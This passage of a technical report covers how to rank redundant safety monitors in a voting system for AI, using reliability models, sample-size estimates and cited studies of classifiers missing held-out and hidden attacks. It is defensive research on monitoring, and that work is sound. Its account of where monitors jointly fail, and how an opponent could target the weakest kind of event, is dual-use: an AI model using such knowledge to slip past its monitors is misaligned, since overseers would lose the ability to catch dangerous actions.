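Huseby and Dahl, in *STK3405*, prove that if components tend to fail together in the sense called association, assuming independence never underestimates the reliability of a parallel system or overestimates that of a series system. For other systems, the error can be positive or negative. In the 2-of-3 vote, the error is +0.003 with e = 0.05 and −0.041 with e = 0.3.

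A good estimate of h is not evidence that the covariance ranking is correct. For k = 2 and e = 0.05, the independence formulas estimate h closely, but for the same detection rates they give covariance importances of 0.0703, 0.0698 and 0.0514. These values are all too low, and monitor 1 ranks first when monitor 2 should.

### The beta factor

The beta factor, β, is the usual simple way to include common-cause failures in a calculation. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, defines it as the probability that, when one channel fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. If all channels have the same failure probability q, the model assigns probability β·q to all channels failing together and (1 − β)·q to each channel failing separately. This is the shared-miss model with e = β·q.

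Littlewood cites calculations for a 2-of-3 system that must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could have a failure probability of up to 0.018. With a realistic allowance for common causes, the limit is about 0.005. Estimates of β from the available data range from 0.07 to 0.4.

A single β does not suit unequal monitors. With e = 0.05, the shared-miss cases make up 15% of monitor 1's misses, 21% of monitor 2's and 34% of monitor 3's. β also changes as a monitor improves. If monitor 3's misses outside the shared-miss cases were halved, the shared-miss portion would rise from 34% to 51%. Littlewood raises the same concern about constant beta factors, because work that removes ordinary failures may not remove the shared ones. There was little hard evidence on whether this happens in practice.

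More detailed models allow a common cause to affect only some components. In the binomial failure rate model, a shock gives each component a certain chance of failing, and a separate "lethal" shock makes them all fail. A lethal shock corresponds to a shared-miss case. Kelly and Hemphill compared estimators for several such models on simulated data that was sparse, like real plant records. The binomial method did best when common-cause failures were extremely rare, but it could underestimate them when failures did not follow the model. The beta factor gave conservative estimates.

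*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to common-cause failures of software in digital control systems.

### When difficulty varies between events

The shared-miss model has only two kinds of dangerous event, but real events may range from obvious to almost undetectable. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, model this range for independently written programs. Their difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program chosen at random from all those that programmers might write fails on input x. For any given input, two such programs fail independently. Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

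(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so separate development does not make failures independent. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate the effect with four possible programs and five inputs. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.0058², or 0.000034, but the correct value is 0.0037, about 110 times as high. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports 429 cases of programs written by AI agents failing together, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

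Difficulty also limits the benefit of adding voters. In a hypothetical case from Eckhardt and Lee, a majority vote needs 17 programs to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, while the independence formula gives 5. If more than half of all possible programs fail on an input, adding programs makes a majority vote more likely to fail on it. In another of their examples, a vote among 7 programs is less likely to fail than a vote among any larger number.

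The Eckhardt–Lee model cannot rank monitors, because it treats every program as a random draw from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989) removed this restriction in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* by giving each development method its own difficulty function. For programs from methods A and B, the probability that both fail is

(average of θ_A)·(average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

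The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two programs can then do better together than independent ones would. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming negative covariance for a real system. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), which applies the model to deep learning, goes too far in describing negative correlation as the result of different difficulty functions, because functions can differ and still be positively correlated.

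Giving monitors different strengths does not always help a 2-of-3 vote either. Suppose monitors 1 and 2 both miss the same 10% of dangerous events, monitors 1 and 3 both miss a second 10%, and monitors 2 and 3 both miss a third 10%, with no overlap. Each monitor misses 20% of events, but the vote misses 30%. Three identical copies of any one of them would miss only 20%.

### Importance at several levels of difficulty

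Giving each monitor its own difficulty function also leads to a general formula for covariance importance. If dangerous events fall into levels of difficulty and the monitors miss independently within each level, covariance importance is the average of I^c(i) over the levels plus the covariance across levels between monitor i's detection rate and the vote's. The probability of being pivotal is the average of I^B(i) over the levels. The shared-miss model has two levels, and every monitor misses all the events in one of them.

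If monitor 3 misses 30% of the 200 hard events and 5% of the 800 easy ones in the earlier example, its overall miss rate is still 10%.

| Monitor | Average I^c within levels | Added by difficulty | Covariance importance | Probability of being pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0467 | 0.0244 | 0.0711 | 0.230 |
| 2 | 0.0491 | 0.0244 | 0.0735 | 0.310 |
| 3 | 0.0322 | 0.0163 | 0.0485 | 0.335 |

The covariance order is 2, 1, 3, as in the log. Unlike in the shared-miss model, the order of the pivotal probabilities can also change. If more than about 51% of dangerous events were hard, monitor 2 would be pivotal more often than monitor 3.

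The ranking by loss from silencing a monitor is more stable. Within each level, where misses are independent, it never ranks a less reliable monitor above a more reliable one. If one monitor is more reliable than another at every level, it never ranks below the other overall, whatever the mix of hard and easy events.

### What the models need from monitor data

With a complete log, a team can still find covariance importance and the pivotal probabilities by counting. The models are useful for predicting what will happen with a new monitor or a different mix of events.

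To fit the shared-miss model, a team needs each monitor's miss rate and the number of events that all the monitors missed. In the log, the 40 joint misses give e = 0.037, which is slightly less than 40 in 1,000 because a few would occur by chance. The team can check the fit against the remaining patterns. The model predicts about 64 events missed by exactly two monitors, but the log has 90. Some events must therefore be hard for two monitors but not for the third, and the shared-miss model leaves these out.

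Estimating the beta factor requires the same counts, with a separate β for each monitor. Values from industrial equipment can't replace these estimates, because they reflect causes such as shared maintenance and operating conditions.

Estimating θ(x) in the Eckhardt–Lee model would take many independently developed monitors, all tested on the same events. The version with separate difficulty functions can be simpler to apply, since it needs independent difficulty ratings and each monitor's miss rate at each level. A team using it should also check whether misses are still correlated within levels. In the example, if misses were independent within each of the two levels, all three monitors would miss about 19 events. The log has 40, so two levels are too few or the monitors share some other weakness.

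Running a language-model monitor several times on the same event does not replace this test, because repeated runs measure how much that monitor's verdict varies by chance and cannot show whether another monitor is likely to misjudge the same event. The estimates also go out of date. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends remeasuring the correlation between models after every update to one of them.

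## How many test cases a ranking needs, and of what kinds

A team estimates each detection reliability p_i by running monitor i on N dangerous test cases and taking the fraction it flags. The standard error of this estimate, the typical size of its chance error, is √(p_i·q_i/N). With 100 cases, it is 4.6 percentage points for monitor 1, 4.0 for monitor 2 and 3.0 for monitor 3. These errors carry over into the importance measures. *Component ranking by Birnbaum importance in presence of epistemic uncertainty* warns that a ranking that neglects them may be wrong, possibly on the unsafe side. *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth* reports that rankings by risk achievement worth also vary notably.

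### The delta method

The delta method estimates how errors in several inputs combine, by treating the result as a straight-line function of small changes in each input. To compare two monitors, apply it to the difference between their importances, D:

1. Write D as a function of the detection reliabilities.
2. Find the rate at which D changes with each p_i.
3. Square each rate, multiply it by p_i·q_i and add up the results to get V.
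4. The standard error of D is √(V/N), so D equals two standard errors when N = 4V/D².

The Birnbaum importances of monitors 3 and 1 differ by D = (p_3 − p_1)·(2p_2 − 1) = 0.12. D changes at a rate of −0.6 with p_1, 0.4 with p_2 and 0.6 with p_3, so V = 0.36 × 0.21 + 0.16 × 0.16 + 0.36 × 0.09 = 0.1336. The difference reaches two standard errors at N = 37, or about 40 cases.

If two monitors were equal, a gap of two standard errors or more would appear about 5% of the time. When N is just large enough for the true difference to equal two standard errors, a test has only an even chance of showing such a gap, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Doubling N raises the chance to about 80%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for the similar problem of comparing two language models on the same questions.

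### Resampling whole cases

The calculation above assumes that the monitors miss independently. A bootstrap avoids this assumption by using the log itself to show how much the results could vary:

1. Draw N cases from the log at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Each case brings every monitor's verdict with it.
2. Count how often each monitor is pivotal, and calculate the covariance between its verdict and the outcome.
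3. Repeat this about 10,000 times.
4. Record how much each difference varies, and how often each monitor ranks above each other one.

Keeping all the monitors' verdicts on a case together preserves any misses they share, whereas drawing each monitor's verdicts separately would make the monitors look independent.

Many test sets contain several versions of the same scenario, which are not independent evidence. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore resamples whole groups of related cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with paraphrases of a question. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A standard error half the correct size makes a test set look four times as large as it is.

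For the log of 1,000 dangerous events from the joint-miss test, a bootstrap would give approximately these standard errors:

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being pivotal, 3 over 2 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 1.4 |
| Probability of being pivotal, 2 over 1 | 0.080 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| Covariance importance, 2 over 1 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.6 |
| Covariance importance, 1 over 3 | 0.024 | 0.007 | 3.6 |

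Monitors 2 and 3 are therefore tied for the highest probability of being pivotal, with monitor 1 behind them. Monitors 1 and 2 are tied ahead of monitor 3 on covariance importance, because monitor 2 would score higher than monitor 1 in only about 72% of the resamples.

### Cases needed for each pair

The next table returns to the original running example, in which the monitors miss independently. It gives the number of dangerous cases needed for each difference to reach two standard errors. One column is for a team that assumes independence and uses the formulas, and the other for a team that counts joint verdicts.

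| Measure | Pair | Difference | Cases, assuming independence | Cases, from joint verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | 1 and 3 | 0.12 | 40 | 90 |
| Birnbaum | 1 and 2 | 0.08 | 150 | 230 |
| Birnbaum | 2 and 3 | 0.04 | 120 | 650 |
| Covariance | 1 and 3 | 0.0204 | 60 | 460 |
| Covariance | 2 and 3 | 0.0202 | 110 | 590 |
| Covariance | 1 and 2 | 0.0002 | 67,000 | 3.3 million |

Counting joint verdicts takes more cases because the covariance depends heavily on events that the vote misses. These are only 9.8% of dangerous events, but they produce about 90% of the sampling variance in the last row. A team that assumes independence doesn't have to wait for them, because it estimates three detection rates from all the cases and multiplies to get the frequency of each joint miss.

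That multiplication is the step most likely to be wrong. If even 1% of dangerous events are shared-miss cases, monitor 2 should rank first on covariance importance, but the independence formulas still rank monitor 1 first, and collecting more cases would only make that wrong order look more certain.

Ranking the two monitors correctly would matter little here. The difference of 0.0002 means that an independent backup for monitor 1 would stop two more events in 10,000 than one for monitor 2. A difference in cost would easily outweigh that, so the team should report a tie and choose on other grounds.

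*Uncertainty in Ranking* (2021) offers a way to report ties. The method lists every ranking consistent with the data and measures uncertainty as the fraction of all possible rankings that are on the list. For covariance importance in the log of 1,000 events, the list contains two of the six possible rankings.

With more monitors, some pairs will differ by two standard errors by chance. *evalci* offers Holm's correction, which sets the strictest limit for the pair with the strongest evidence. For ten monitors, which make 45 pairs, that limit is about 3.3 standard errors. The same difference needs about 2.7 times as many cases to reach that limit as to reach two standard errors.

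### Monitors that never miss in testing

Both methods fail if a monitor flags every test case. The estimate of p_i·q_i is then zero, and no bootstrap resample contains a miss, so the monitor appears perfect, with no uncertainty.

A monitor with miss rate q flags N independent dangerous cases in a row with probability (1 − q)^N. This probability falls to 5% when q is about 3/N, so if a monitor misses none of N cases, its miss rate could still be as high as about 3/N at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule for N above 30 to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. A monitor that catches all 300 dangerous cases in a test may still miss 1% of such cases.

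Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result for software. If a program has run for some time without failing, someone with no prior knowledge of it should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, a monitor that has caught 1,000 dangerous events in a row has about an even chance of catching all of the next 1,000. A stronger claim needs other evidence, such as experience with similar systems, but Littlewood and Strigini find that such evidence usually adds little.

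If three monitors each catch all 1,000 test cases, the data cannot rank them. The estimated Birnbaum and covariance importances in a 2-of-3 vote are all zero, and each monitor's true miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3%.

Telling very good monitors apart takes many test cases. Suppose monitor A misses one dangerous event in 1,000, B misses two, and C misses one. Assuming the monitors miss events independently, telling A from B takes about 12,000 cases by Birnbaum importance and about 16,000 by covariance importance. Estimating covariance importance by counting joint verdicts instead takes about 12 million cases, because A and C both miss only one event in a million.

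### Cases that people or models write

AI catastrophes are too rare and too harmful for anyone to collect thousands of real ones, so people or language models write the test cases, in whatever number is needed. By the 3/N rule, a monitor that catches all of 10,000 model-written cases probably misses fewer than 0.03% of similar cases, but this doesn't limit its miss rate for real catastrophes. The 0.03% figure also requires the 10,000 cases to be independent, which slight variations on a few ideas are not.

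Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much performance can change on new data. Fomin trained probes on the internal activations of four language models, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including ordinary requests and several kinds of attack. The main metric was the probability that a random attack gets a higher danger score than a random harmless prompt. It was at least 0.996 for every model when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but between 0.829 and 0.920 when Fomin tested on a dataset held out entirely from training.

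On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. With 10,000 test prompts, the standard error is less than half a percentage point, which is too small to indicate that a 25-point drop was possible. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the probes learned to recognize the datasets. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, and several datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts. Fomin does not claim to have proved that this caused the drop, and removing the features that depended most on particular datasets hardly changed the scores.

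The size of the drop also varied between monitors, which matters more for a ranking. The probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-2B had scored almost the same on familiar datasets, but on a held-out set of attacks aimed at AI agents, the Llama probe caught 98.9% and the Qwen probe caught none.

*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a similar failure in a text-analysis competition, where a trained safety classifier scored 0.834 on validation data but 0.448 on the test set. The final entry combined several signals in a vote with k = 1, so a case was flagged as unsafe if any one signal flagged it, and scored 0.660.

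A team should therefore test its monitors on cases from several unrelated sources, including at least one that was not used to train them. If the ranking differs between sources, collecting more cases from one source will not resolve the difference.

### How the mix of cases changes the order

A detection reliability is an average over kinds of dangerous event, weighted by how common each kind is, so it can change when the mix of events changes. Doctors call a similar problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed among high-risk patients typically detects a smaller share of cases when doctors use it on a lower-risk population.

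Suppose dangerous events are either harmful commands or harmful messages, and that the monitors miss independently within each kind.

| | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 | System reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of commands | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.928 |
| Detection of messages | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.849 |
| Probability of being pivotal, commands | 0.185 | 0.365 | 0.395 | |
| Probability of being pivotal, messages | 0.425 | 0.325 | 0.395 | |

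If 25% of the events are messages, the average detection reliabilities are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, as in the running example. A team that saw only these averages would not know that monitor 1 is the best at detecting messages. Both rankings change with the mix:

| Share of messages | Order by probability of being pivotal | Order by covariance importance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 25% | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3 |
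| 50% | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 75% | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 100% | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |

Even with no change to the monitors themselves, monitor 1 becomes more likely than monitor 2 to be pivotal when messages make up more than 64% of events, and more likely than monitor 3 when they make up more than 87.5%.

Real classifiers also differ in which kinds of event they catch best. In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 classifiers on cases from eight fields, written by language models to break particular safety rules. In finance, a classifier based on GPT-4o caught 76% of the harmful cases and MDJudge 2 caught 63%. In education, the GPT-4o classifier caught 52% and MDJudge 2 caught 68%. The published scores imply that MDJudge 2 also raised fewer false alarms in education, so a looser threshold does not explain its lead there.

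Aegis Defensive, a third classifier, caught 61% in finance and 55% in education. If these three classifiers voted 2-of-3 and their misses were independent, the GPT-4o classifier would rank first in Birnbaum importance in finance and last in education.

Fomin found that the ranking of two widely used classifiers depended on the kind of test case. LlamaGuard caught 97% of openly harmful requests and 27% of attacks hidden in outside data such as emails. PromptGuard 2 caught 37% of each. In a test set with only these two kinds, LlamaGuard would have the higher overall detection rate if more than about 14% of the cases were openly harmful requests. Whoever assembles the test set can therefore unintentionally determine which classifier ranks higher.

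The mix also changes over time. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of toxic-content classifiers, points out that a classifier can start missing more harmful text even when the text as a whole has hardly changed. Overall statistics alone could fail to reveal this, so *DriftGuard* adds separate checks on harmful content and on the risk of misses.

### An opponent who chooses the events

Average importance is useful only if the test mix resembles what the system will face. Someone trying to cause harm can choose the kind of event, so there may be no stable mix to estimate. Partly for this reason, Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recommend measuring intrusion detectors by category of attack. They also note that intruders may exploit a weakness intensively once they find it. A kind of event that was 1% of last month's traffic could then become most of this month's.

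The team should instead calculate system reliability and rank the monitors separately for each kind, then base its decision on the worst result. Suppose the team has to remove one monitor from the example with commands and messages, and both remaining monitors must then flag an event to stop it.

| Monitor removed | Commands | Messages | Average with 25% messages | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.808 | 0.488 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
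| 2 | 0.618 | 0.638 | 0.623 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.553 |

Removing monitor 1 does the least damage on average but the most against an opponent who sends only messages. The vote would then stop fewer than half of those messages. Removing monitor 2 gives the best worst-case result.

Which monitor to improve can change in the same way. Monitor 3 has the highest average probability of being pivotal, but the vote is weakest on messages, where monitor 1 is pivotal most often. Raising monitor 1's detection of messages by one point adds 0.425 points to system reliability on messages, compared with 0.395 for the same rise in monitor 3. Once the vote is as reliable on messages as on commands, the opponent has no reason to prefer messages, and the team has to consider both kinds again.

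Results by kind can also give a guarantee that holds even if the monitors' misses are not independent. If one flag is enough, monitors 1 and 3 together miss no more events of each kind than the better monitor for that kind misses alone, so they miss at most 5% of commands and 15% of messages. An opponent who knows only the kinds, and cannot pick out particular events within them, therefore gets at most 15% of events past the pair. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same limit to a mix of attacks, weighting each category by its frequency.

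An opponent who can search within a kind may do better, because a rate for messages averages over many different messages. Fomin warns that holding out datasets tests a fixed change in the data, not how someone adapts to the monitor. Testing against people trying to get past the monitors is a separate task, and its results belong in the table of kinds.

Dividing the test cases into more kinds requires more cases in total. If a team divides 1,000 cases equally among 20 kinds, each kind has 50, and a monitor that misses none of the 50 could still miss 6% of such events. Picking the worst of the 20 results also exaggerates how often the monitor misses that kind. A monitor with a true miss rate of 10% for every kind would typically show about 18% for its worst one. The team should test the monitor on new cases of that kind before redesigning the vote because of the result.
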